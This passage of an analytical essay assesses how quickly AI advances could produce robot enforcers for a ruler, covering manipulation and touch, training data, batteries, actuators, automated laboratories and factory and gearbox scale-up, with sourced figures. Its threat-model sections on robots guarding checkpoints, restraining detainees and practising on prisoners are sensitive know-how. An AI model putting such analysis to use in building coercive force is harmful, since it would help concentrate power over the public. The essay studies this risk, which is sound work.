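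Handling objects is harder than flying or walking. A racing drone touches only air. A walking robot touches the ground with a few hard feet and can correct a slip with its next step, but a robot hand that drops a glass can't correct the mistake. Soft objects are harder still, because a sleeve or a bag can fold in countless ways and changes shape as soon as the robot touches it.

Randomised training doesn't show how a robot will handle events that nobody thought to include. The walking robot's friction range went no lower than 0.5, while wet ice can be below 0.1, so its training wouldn't reveal how it behaves on such ice. It might cope. OpenAI's hand kept turning the cube when people put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked it with a toy giraffe, none of which had happened in training. But the team didn't measure how much worse the hand performed, and a commander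 would want such a measurement before sending robots into a burning building or a crowd throwing paint.

### Learning from recordings

If the physics is too hard to write down, a robot can instead learn from recordings of real movement. A robot foundation model is a large network trained on recordings from many tasks so that it can serve as a starting point for new ones. The most common type is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", and returns motor commands. It can build on a model already trained on pictures and text, so it mainly needs robot data to learn how to move.

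A world model instead learns to predict what will happen next. Given the current camera view and a proposed action, it predicts the view that would follow, and a robot can use those predictions to compare plans or to practise. It is in effect a simulator that nobody had to program. In principle it could learn how cloth folds from recordings of cloth, but it will be unreliable about anything the recordings don't show, such as how hard someone is squeezing.

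By August 2026, according to Binder, large language models could run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, while networks trained on recordings of people operating robots remotely could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Combining the two kinds of model makes sense, because a large model can decide what to do next while a smaller, faster one handles the movements. But robots that fold laundry don't disprove the sceptics who already thought that kind of task feasible. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Rodney Brooks, had pointed out that folding towels requires little force, no sense of touch and a precision of only 1 to 3 cm.

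#### The data gap

The main difficulty is the shortage of robot recordings, which *Android Dreams* also describes. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the biggest set of robot recordings he knew of held about one year. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but it is extremely difficult to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. In Goldberg and Euchner (2026), *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, an interview from January, he still described a massive shortage, especially for manipulation.

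Simulation could easily supply enough practice. At the rate of the walking experiment, a thousand GPUs would produce 100,000 years of it in about 15 days. But simulations are not accurate enough for manipulation.

Goldberg doesn't expect the gap to last forever either. He thinks companies should combine learned models with older engineering methods to build robots that do a narrow job reliably, then use the data from that job to teach them related ones. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, and has used it to help its machines learn to stack packages too. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in.

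Data collection could speed up a great deal as the number of robots grows. In *Android Dreams*, the leading firm has 100,000 robots. If each recorded ten hours of work a day, they would gather over 40,000 years of data in a year. The data would have to be varied, however, because even ten thousand robots sorting packages would learn very little about stairwells.

A 20-year-old has learned to use her hands in about 13 years of waking life. Evolution gave her a head start, but the comparison suggests that the 100,000 years in Goldberg's argument reflects how inefficiently today's networks learn more than how much there is to know. If an AGI learned new skills as quickly as a person does, it would need much less data. Goldberg's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slow progress before AGI, but a weaker reason to expect a long delay after it.

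### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

However fast robots learn, they need suitable data, and Brooks thinks they lack it. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the great successes of machine learning all relied on earlier work on how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and vision networks copy how animal brains process neighbouring points of an image. Language models depend on writing, which people invented to send speech across time and distance. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

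Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see and can feel the rest of her hand. Human hands have around 17,000 of the touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks concluded in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

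Readers of Brooks's essay raised some good objections. One brought up Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she moves very differently from other people and couldn't do most factory or nursing jobs. She also couldn't pull the right object out of a bag without looking, as most people do without thinking. Another reader proposed using other sensors instead. Brooks had no objection to that, and said he was claiming only that ordinary video, which Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure were relying on, would not be enough.

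That is a much narrower claim than his headline. Work on better sensors has also begun. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, about 10 cm from the wearer's own hand. When the wearer picks something up with the robot hand, the system records both the movement and the contact. Brooks thinks this is still far from capturing human touch, but better than video.

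The numbed woman did eventually light the match. For many purposes, a robot that takes four times as long would be acceptable, particularly if it could work all night. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. He thinks simple grippers can do a lot with enough intelligence and patience, and that factories could redesign jobs to avoid the need for fingers, for example by mounting a tool directly on the arm. This is plausible for factories, where the owner controls everything in the building, but a police robot has to deal with doors, pockets and people as it finds them.

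Roboticists are divided. According to The Robot Report, researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich have described a heated debate over whether to collect more data or to rely on traditional engineering. Scientific American contrasts Brooks with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who described the problem in March 2025 as "a few-years-away problem". Almost everyone involved has a commercial interest in the debate. Nvidia makes the chips on which companies train robots, Brooks's firm makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for the same investors, and Ambi uses the mixture of methods that Goldberg recommends.

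### Would an AGI already know how?

Binder claims that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. The case for this is strong because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job, which surgeons and submersible pilots already do. An AGI in Binder's sense could therefore, almost by definition, operate a robot at least as well as a skilled human using a screen and controls.

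But that also means the definition guarantees little. Holson points out that today's remote operators get little or no information about force or touch, and that they can open and close the whole hand but find it hard to control individual fingers. A system that merely matched them would have the same limits. It could drive a robot down a corridor, open a door and look under a bed, but it might not be able to find a knife in someone's coat by feel.

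An AGI could well do better than human operators, since it could read every motor and sensor directly instead of through a headset. It might also practise in simulation, notice where the real robot behaved differently and correct the physics model without waiting for an engineer. This would probably shorten the software stage from years to months for tasks where mistakes do little harm and the robot can try again straight away. Brooks's objection would then apply mainly to the robot's body.

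### People who resist

Restraining someone involves nearly everything that simulators handle badly. A human body is soft, jointed and covered in loose clothing, and the person can see what the robot is trying to do and work against it. For example, someone who notices that the robot is slow to turn left will keep moving to its left.

Engineers could train a second policy to play the detainee and have it struggle against the robot's policy in simulation. That would produce as many struggles as they wanted, but the simulated detainee would learn to exploit any mistake in the physics and wouldn't necessarily behave like a frightened person. Real people panic, get tired, stop breathing or pretend to give up. The reward would also be difficult to write, because engineers would have to specify how much pressure on a person's chest is too much and for how long. That requires a model of injury as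 well as a model of movement.

Developers can't make up for this with real practice either. Learning by trial and error requires mistakes, and a mistake here could break someone's arm or kill them. Volunteers in padded suits would help, but they wouldn't fight as hard as people trying to escape arrest. Police body cameras have presumably filmed many arrests, but the view is often blocked at the crucial moment, and video doesn't measure force.

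Today's humanoids can be dangerous even to people standing nearby. Brooks explains that they keep their balance by pumping a lot of energy into stiff legs, and if they fall anyway, the legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. The danger grows quickly with size, because a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size robot that is walking. A commenter who appeared to speak for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics replied that 24 months was a conservative timeline for a robot that could safely work alongside people in industry, but Brooks wasn't convinced. That timeline also covers only work alongside colleagues, who wouldn't try to knock the robot over as people resisting an enforcer might.

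All this assumes the developers care whether anyone gets hurt. A ruler who didn't care could accept a much cruder robot and let it practise on prisoners. The software would then be ready sooner, though officers and the public might react badly to the injuries.

Many of an enforcer's other duties, such as patrolling, standing guard, watching a crowd and blocking a street, involve no wrestling. They mostly require a robot to move around and recognise what it sees, and these skills already transfer best from simulation to the real world. A ruler might therefore have robots that can hold a checkpoint years before any that can make an arrest, and would need people to make arrests in the meantime.

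## How AI research could speed up motors, batteries and materials

Even a robot with the skills to guard a checkpoint would have to stay there all day, and today's humanoids run out of power within a few hours. Their joints can overheat or wear out, and their hands are far less sensitive to touch than human hands. Control software can reduce some of these problems, for instance by choosing movements that use less energy, but the rest depends on motors, gears and batteries, which AI could help engineers improve. How much time that would save depends on how much of the work is design rather than physical steps, such as heating materials in a furnace or running a gear until it wears out.

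### How long a humanoid can run

A robot's running time is the energy in its battery divided by the power it draws, or $t = E/P$. Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026), in *Stay Seated*, measured the power draw of a Unitree G1, a child-sized Chinese humanoid. It drew 111 watts just to stand still, and its battery holds 421 watt-hours, so

$$t = \frac{421.2\ \text{Wh}}{111.06\ \text{W}} \approx 3.8\ \text{hours}.$$

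This comes from a single 60-second trial. The G1 uses power even when it isn't moving because its motors have to keep pushing to stop its legs from folding. Sitting it on a chair saved only about 10 watts, though, so most of the power presumably went to its computers, its sensors and holding up the rest of its body.

Moving takes more power. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) lists a battery life of two hours for the G1 and names batteries as one of the main hardware limits on humanoids. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* claims five hours for the company's latest model. Boston Dynamics (2026) says its Atlas runs for four hours, or two with heavy lifting.

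| Robot and activity | Battery | Average power | Running time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, standing | 421 Wh | 111 W | 3.8 hours | Measured power |
| Unitree G1, in use | 421 Wh | About 210 W (implied) | 2 hours | Survey figure |
| Figure 03 | 2,300 Wh | 460 W (implied) | 5 hours | Maker's claim |
| Atlas, ordinary work | Not given | Not given | 4 hours | Maker's claim |
| Atlas, heavy lifting | Not given | Not given | 2 hours | Maker's claim |

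Doubling a robot's battery less than doubles its running time, because the robot has to carry the extra weight. Suppose the battery makes up a tenth of the robot's weight and power draw rises in proportion to weight. Doubling the battery then makes the robot 10% heavier and increases running time by 82%. A second doubling increases it by only 69%. Better packaging avoids this penalty. Figure reports that it has raised the energy density of its batteries by 94% over three generations, partly by making the casing serve as part of the robot's torso.

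A robot's running time hardly matters near a charging station. Boston Dynamics claims that Atlas can swap its own battery in three minutes and that a battery charges in an hour and a half. A spare would therefore be full before the robot needed it, even during heavy lifting, and swaps would take up about 2% of the robot's working time. This would work in a prison or a ministry. A force sent to search villages would need vans full of batteries, and people could block the vans.

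A robot enforcer's battery would also have to survive attacks. Figure designed its battery casing to withstand a one-metre drop onto concrete, and overheated a cell to check that no flames got out, but a crowd attacking with bricks and petrol would be a harsher test.

### Joints and hands

Atlas can lift 50 kg briefly but only 30 kg repeatedly. An adult protester who goes limp weighs more than either limit, so carrying the protester away would take two or three of these robots.

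The difference between the two figures shows why peak torque, the greatest turning force a joint can produce, is a poor guide to the work a robot can sustain. In *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, Sunbeam (2025) criticizes companies for claiming "human-level" joints without specifying the posture, the speed or how long the joint can keep going. Climbing stairs requires steady torque at low speed without overheating, while pushing off in a brisk walk requires torque from an ankle that is already turning fast. Sunbeam proposes testing warmed-up joints at the angles and speeds people actually use, but applies the scoring system only to a hypothetical robot, so the paper doesn't show how close real robots are to human-level performance.

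A gearbox with ratio $N$ multiplies the motor's torque by roughly $N$, but multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by $N^2$. High gearing lets a small motor lift a heavy load, but it also makes the limb hard to push back and slow to yield when it hits someone. Low gearing lets the limb yield more easily, but the motor has to be bigger or run hotter to lift the same load.

Gears also waste energy. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (Deniz, Vega and Parsons, 2026) found that friction was the largest loss at five of the seven joints in the robot's left arm. Heat in the motor windings was the largest at the other two, the elbow and one of the three shoulder joints. Better gears and lubricants might therefore extend running time as well as the life of the joints.

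Robot hands are further behind. Sunbeam counts 110 separate joint movements in the human body, 68 of them in the fingers and toes, while Atlas has 56 in total. Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palms, which is a start on the problem Brooks describes, but Boston Dynamics gives no figure for how sensitive they are.

### Searching for a better actuator

Designing an actuator means choosing a gearbox and the motor's dimensions, magnets and windings, and each choice affects the others. An engineer can try a few dozen combinations by hand, but Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) used a computer to try thousands in *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*.

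They began by simulating a G1 walking, climbing stairs and jumping, to find how much torque its hips and knees needed. Jumping needed the most, with a peak of 139 newton-metres, against 103 for fast walking. Detailed simulation of a motor's magnetic field is too slow to repeat for every candidate, so for each of seven motor layouts they sampled 1,000 designs and fitted a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to predict how a new design would perform. A search program then combined and altered the better designs over 30 generations. It also calculated the best way to jump with each candidate, since a robot may jump higher with a motor that has worse specifications if the timing is right.

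The team built one of the resulting designs and compared it with a widely used commercial actuator. The new actuator weighed 19% less and produced 35.7 newton-metres per kilogram in sustained use, compared with 22.3. At twice the rated torque, a test leg jumped 84 cm with the new actuator and 75 cm with the commercial one. However, the new gearbox has a ratio of almost 33 instead of 9. For the same motor, that would multiply the inertia at the joint by 13, which may be fine for jumping but is a drawback for holding someone's arm.

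The simulation had also predicted a jump of 101 cm. Putting the real motor's measured properties and weight into the model accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Huang and colleagues attribute the rest to effects they hadn't modelled, such as losses in the gears. An AGI could run searches like this for every joint in a robot at once, but it would still have to build the motors to find out where the model was wrong. The experiment measured how high the leg jumped but not how long the gearbox would last, which could be as little as a month.

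### New materials and automated laboratories

Some improvements, such as much denser batteries, may need new materials. AI can already propose new materials far faster than anyone can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which looked stable enough to be worth trying to make.

The same year, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab appeared to show how robots might keep up. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. In a 2024 critique, Leeman and colleagues questioned whether the automated analysis was reliable. They also pointed out that the analysis had neglected disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal. Overlooking disorder can make a known material look new.

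The laboratory's researchers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later addressed both complaints in *Author Correction*. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they upheld 36 of the 40 successes they had reported from 57 targets in 17 days, and called the other four inconclusive. They also narrowed their claim of novelty to mean only that the materials were new to the prediction system. So the robots did run the experiments, but the software was less good at identifying what they had made.

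A newer version works in a sealed box of nitrogen, so it can handle materials that air would ruin. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, used it to look for solid electrolytes, which could replace the flammable liquid in today's batteries. Agents running on GPT-5 examined earlier results, proposed new recipes and sent them to the robots, which made 352 samples. One of the agents' first 75 proposals produced a sample that was both pure enough and conductive enough, compared with four of their last 75. Luck could account for a good deal of that rise. People still sealed the samples by hand for X-ray analysis.

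AI can also save time by choosing fewer and better experiments. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked out how to grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. The agents wrote down their current theory, then tested conditions they expected to fail as well as ones they expected to work. After 18 experiments, they had found that good films grow only between about 650 and 690 °C. The material was already well known, so the agents found a recipe quickly but didn't discover anything a robot maker could use.

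### When only part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law, the limit that Anthropic ran into with code review, can be written as a formula. If AI makes a share $p$ of a project $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $s = 100$, a project that used to take 100 days takes 30 days for the part AI doesn't speed up and 0.7 days for the rest, which is about 3.3 times faster. Raising $s$ to a million would save less than one more day.

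The nitrogen-box laboratory is an extreme case. Heating a sample takes an average of 21 hours, while measuring out the powders takes 19 minutes, mixing them takes 20, and grinding the sample and preparing it for X-rays takes 37. If robots did everything except the heating instantly, each sample would be ready only 6% sooner.

Battery development has a similar problem, because engineers measure a battery's life by charging and discharging it until it fades. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict early how many cycles each of 123 large lithium-ion cells, of eight types, would last before losing a tenth of its capacity. Their system first fits a physical model to a cell's first 50 cycles to estimate what is happening inside it. A second model, trained on public data from much smaller and older cells, uses those estimates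 to predict the cell's lifetime. A third uses these predictions to estimate the lifetimes of the remaining cells without testing them. With data from 51% of the cells, the average error was 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ordinary testing would have taken 1,333 days, compared with 33 days for their method.

Suppose the rest of the project, designing the cells and building prototypes, takes another 500 days (a number invented for illustration).

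| What gets faster | Days left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,833 | None |
| Design and prototypes, by 100 times | 1,338 | 1.4 times |
| Life testing, from 1,333 days to 33 | 533 | 3.4 times |
| Both | 38 | 48 times |

The last row is too optimistic, since someone still has to make the prototypes. But it shows that brilliant AI designers would achieve little on their own if testing took as long as it does now, and that predicting test results could matter more than better designs.

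The predictions may be less reliable for a really new kind of battery, which might fail in a way that no earlier battery did. Old data would then be little help. All eight types were lithium-ion cells, though some used newer materials such as silicon. Good accuracy on average is also little help in judging the risk of the rare cell that catches fire. Several of the researchers work for a battery maker, Farasis Energy, which had spent five years developing and validating the cells and so could check the predictions against real lifetimes. A company with an entirely new design would have to wait for its own lifetime data before it could do the same.

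### Accelerated tests and parallel trials

Gears pose the same difficulty. A robot that works eight hours a day for five years puts 14,600 hours on its joints. A test bench running day and night would take 608 days to match that.

Engineers can shorten the test by making it harsher. For ball bearings, a common rule is that life falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load wears a bearing out eight times as fast and cuts the test to 76 days. But the rule holds only while the part fails in the same way. Under too much load, a gear tooth that would have worn down slowly may snap instead, or the grease may break down first. Heating a battery to age it faster has the same problem, because enough heat sets off reactions that would never happen in normal use. AI could help by modelling how parts fail, but engineers would still need some slow tests to check the model.

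Laboratories can also get around the problem by running many tests at once. In Fei and colleagues' laboratory, two furnaces each heat up to six samples together, so they can finish one sample every 105 minutes on average instead of one every 21 hours. Six full furnaces could keep pace with the slowest of the other steps. With enough copies of every machine, the laboratory could have made all 352 samples in about a day, but the agents would have had to choose every recipe before seeing any results. When each experiment depends on the last, ten rounds of heating still take almost nine days.

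Parallel trials are most useful for faults that strike at random. If a wiring fault strikes once in 10,000 hours on average, a thousand robots would show about a hundred cases in six weeks. The trial would miss a gear that starts to fail after 5,000 hours, since none of the robots would have run that long. A ruler in a hurry might field the robots anyway and learn from experience which parts fail first. That would save time at the start, but a flaw that took a year to appear would turn up in the whole force at about the same time.

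### Are today's bodies good enough?

If they are, most of this research could happen after the robots were at work. Binder thinks so, and his forecast of an industrial explosion assumes no new technology. He also has an economic argument for why machines needn't last as long as people. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. It does about $5,000 worth of work a week, so even a robot that broke down every week could be worth having if each repair cost much less than that. This assumes that the robot works as well and as fast as the person, which no humanoid yet does at most jobs.

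Lee is more doubtful that fragile machines would be enough, and he suspects that a body to match a human one could take decades to develop. In his debate with Cotra, he accepted that weekly breakdowns would be tolerable if AI needed only a thousand bodies, because it could keep replacing them, but he thinks an economy needs far more.

A robot police force would fall in between. Suppose three million robots each broke a limb every week. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that all of Atlas's limbs can be removed and reattached in under five minutes. At five minutes a robot, the swaps would take about 6,250 full-time technicians, which a large state could easily manage. Rebuilding three million broken limbs a week would be much harder. Quick replacement can make up for parts that don't last only if there are enough spares, and gears and magnets may already be scarce.

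AI could also shorten Lee's timeline of decades, by an amount that depends on $p$. Suppose people would need 30 years to invent a truly human-like hand. If AI made 70% of that work 100 times faster, the hand would still take about nine years. If AI sped up 95% of the work that much, the hand would take less than two. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because the number of slow experiments an unfamiliar technology will need can't be known in advance. Superintelligence might need fewer experiments than people would, as the agents that grew the battery films did on a small scale, but it couldn't make a material age any faster.

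For most enforcement work, a ruler wouldn't have to wait for such a hand. A machine that guards a gate could stand on wheels, so its motors wouldn't have to hold it up, and could plug into the wall. One that patrols a prison could change its battery at the end of each corridor. Existing motors and batteries are probably good enough for both jobs, even if they need frequent repair. Lee's doubts apply most to searching and restraining people, which require sensitive hands and joints that are strong but yield quickly. Control software is also furthest behind on these duties, so a ruler who wanted machines to do them would probably have to wait for both better hardware and better software.

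## How fast factories and suppliers could raise robot output

A few thousand robots would be of little use to a ruler, even if each could guard a gate. New control software could reach every existing robot within days, but factories would still have to build more robots. In the first few years, people would have to run those factories because there would be too few capable robots to do much of the work. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, estimated how fast output could grow during that period without help from superintelligence or from robots that build robots.

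### What factories make now

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids, because it starts from a larger base and buyers have practical uses for the machines, including security and surveillance. The cheapest four-legged model costs about $1,600.

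Humanoid output has grown a little more slowly in 2026 than the trend implies. If output doubled every six months, it would rise from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint also counted 16,000 in 2025, so its 2026 figures can be compared with the trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports shipments of over 22,000 in the first half of the year. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) gives the firm's count for the first nine months as over 38,000, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Staying on the trend would require about 26,000 shipments in the fourth quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000 and the doubling time about seven months.

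Other firms' counts differ so much that mixing them could produce a misleading trend. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites a total of just over 13,000, and CGTN (2026) cites about 18,000. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone.

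Few of these machines could do an enforcer's job even with perfect software. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data, and only 18% went to factories and warehouses. Many are also small. CGTN reported that only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids shipped in 2025 by AgiBot, the market leader, were full-size.

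### Growth after a demand shock

If robots became able to do most manual work, demand for them would suddenly surge. Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand, most of them in wartime, and compared how fast output grew each year before and after each surge.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
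| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | About 1.7 |

They consider speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.2 the most relevant and apply them to a shock at the end of 2027. They assume that by then factories are making humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year and that output doubles every nine months, or multiplies by about 2.5 a year. Three years later, annual output would be between

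$$200{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 1.4)^3 \approx 8.6 \text{ million}$$

and

$$200{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 2.2)^3 \approx 33 \text{ million},$$

close to their published range of 10 to 30 million.

The starting point looks reasonable. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, so output would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. The upper estimate is harder to believe because it requires output to multiply by 5.5 every year, faster than anything in the table grew. If annual humanoid output instead multiplied by 2.8 each year, as American fighter production did, it would reach 4.4 million. At the growth rate of Soviet tank production, it would reach 1.4 million, and at that of American tank production, 18 million.

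On the other hand, a machine that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more to buyers than anything in the table, so companies could spend more to remove each obstacle. Wartime governments had a different advantage because they could order whole industries to switch products. A ruler determined to have a robot force might have both advantages.

### Building and converting plants

Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build with unlimited money, though 10 to 12 months is more usual there. In most Western countries a new factory would take two years or more, so converting car plants would be quicker. Ford switched a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

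In July 2026, Tesla announced that it was closing the Model S and Model X lines at its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for its Optimus humanoid robot, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi* (2026). It plans a capacity of a million robots a year. NDTV Profit's *The US Cannot Break China's Grip On Robotics* reports that production began in August. The next year or two should show how close a converted car plant can come to making robots as fast as it made cars.

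To estimate how much floor space robots need, Denain and Rivière start with Agility Robotics' factory, RoboFab. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year, which they reduce to 6,000 to be cautious. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, so 10 million a year would need

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{0.09} \approx 110 \text{ million square feet},$$

or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab itself makes only 150 to 500 robots a year at present, 12 to 40 times fewer than the calculation assumes. The better reason to accept the figure is that car factories, which do similar assembly work, turn out about 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

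Based on other large plants, Denain and Rivière expect that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at its ratio of workers to floor space, the factories would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to be more efficient than that, but a country the size of China or the United States could supply even the higher number of workers.

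A robot police force would need much less. The Louisville plant has three million square feet, which is enough to make 270,000 humanoids a year at the assumed density. Four plants like it could make over a million a year if suppliers could deliver the parts.

### Gearboxes

The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints. Dividing the world's yearly output of a part by the number in each robot gives a ceiling on how many robots factories could make each year. Denain and Rivière calculate this ceiling for a fairly simple humanoid that uses three kinds of reducer.

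| Reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Per humanoid | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The scarcest component limits production, so current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the output of 2025. There would be enough torque and joint-position sensors for 1.25 million a year. Cameras, bearings and batteries are no obstacle, since suppliers already make them in enormous numbers.

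The 500,000 figure overstates what is possible today because it leaves no reducers for other buyers. It also assumes basic hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if a more dexterous humanoid needed 36 strain wave reducers instead of 12, the ceiling would drop to about 330,000. Robots that search and restrain people would then be harder to mass-produce as well as harder to train, while robot guards could use simple grippers.

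But suppliers can also expand. Although reducers have to be accurate to micrometres, they are far easier to make than chips and don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think it could rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. A thirtyfold rise over three years would mean output multiplying by 3.1 each year, slightly faster than American fighter production grew during the war.

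Chinese manufacturers have started moving into robot parts. The state-run Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) describes a maker of heated towel rails that has won an order for load-bearing joint parts from a North American humanoid company. Jiangsu Leili, which used to make almost only home-appliance motors, now supplies tiny motors for robot hands. Robot parts brought in only 0.77% of its sales in the first half of 2026, so it presumably has a lot of skilled staff and machinery it could redirect if orders jumped.

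Parts that have little to do with movement can also run short. According to *Elon Musk's 10 Million Robot Problem*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, Tesla has halved the planned memory of its next robot chip, which Elon Musk said was the only way to get enough chips to make Optimus at scale.

### The end of 2030

Denain and Rivière consider both factories and parts supply to estimate how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 if the shock came at the end of 2027.

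| Type of robot | Achievable | Plausible | Near or past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

For humanoids, these numbers are lower than those from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed production.

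Drone production could increase within the first year. Drone makers already produce a thousand times as many units as humanoid makers, and Ukrainian workshops have shown that they don't need to wait for special factories. Propellers, and perhaps chips, would eventually run short, but propellers are much easier to mass-produce than precision gearboxes. Even so, the lower range assumes a bigger shock than the war in Ukraine. On the current trend, the world would be making about 26 million drones a year by the end of 2027. If output then grew by 32% a year, the rate the war produced for small camera-guided drones, it would reach only about 60 million a year by the end of 2030.

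If humanoid output rose steadily from 200,000 a year to 2 million over the three years, factories would make about 2.3 million in total. That is comparable to the number of police in a large country, but warehouses, builders and other governments would want the robots too. A ruler could seize the output of domestic factories, but not of foreign ones.

The ruler might also need fewer robots than officers. Guarding one post around the clock takes at least four people who each work 40 hours a week. One robot that swaps its own batteries could cover most of those hours, with a few spares for breakdowns. If two robots replaced every four guards, a million robots could replace two million guards. So a state that controlled half of world output might have enough robots for its guard posts about three years after the shock. Those three years start when useful robots exist, which could be well after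 AGI.

### A billion robots from car plants

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses rough figures for cost and industrial capacity to estimate that output could reach a billion robots a year within five years, an estimate Kokotajlo later responded to. Todd expects prices to fall as output grows. In the solar industry, costs have dropped by about 20% with each doubling of production. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,000, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. A robot at that price that worked non-stop for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour before maintenance and power, so companies would want enormous numbers of them.

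To estimate supply, Todd compares weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. He takes a car to weigh 1,500 kg and a robot 80 kg, and assumes that only half of the car industry's capacity would carry over:

$$\frac{90 \text{ million} \times 1{,}500 \times 0.5}{80} \approx 844 \text{ million robots a year},$$

which he rounds up to a billion.

The calculation assumes that a kilogram of robot is as easy to make as two kilograms of car, so each plant would make more than nine robots in place of every car. But much of a car's weight is sheet steel, glass and seats, while a robot packs dozens of motors and gearboxes into a much smaller body. The floor-space figures suggest a ratio closer to one robot per car, which *AI 2027* also uses. Converting every car plant in the world would then yield about 80 million robots a year and end car production.

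Parts are an even bigger problem. Building 844 million robots a year, with six planetary reducers each, would take about 5 billion reducers, some 1,700 times what suppliers make now. Denain and Rivière's most optimistic scenario is a thirtyfold expansion.

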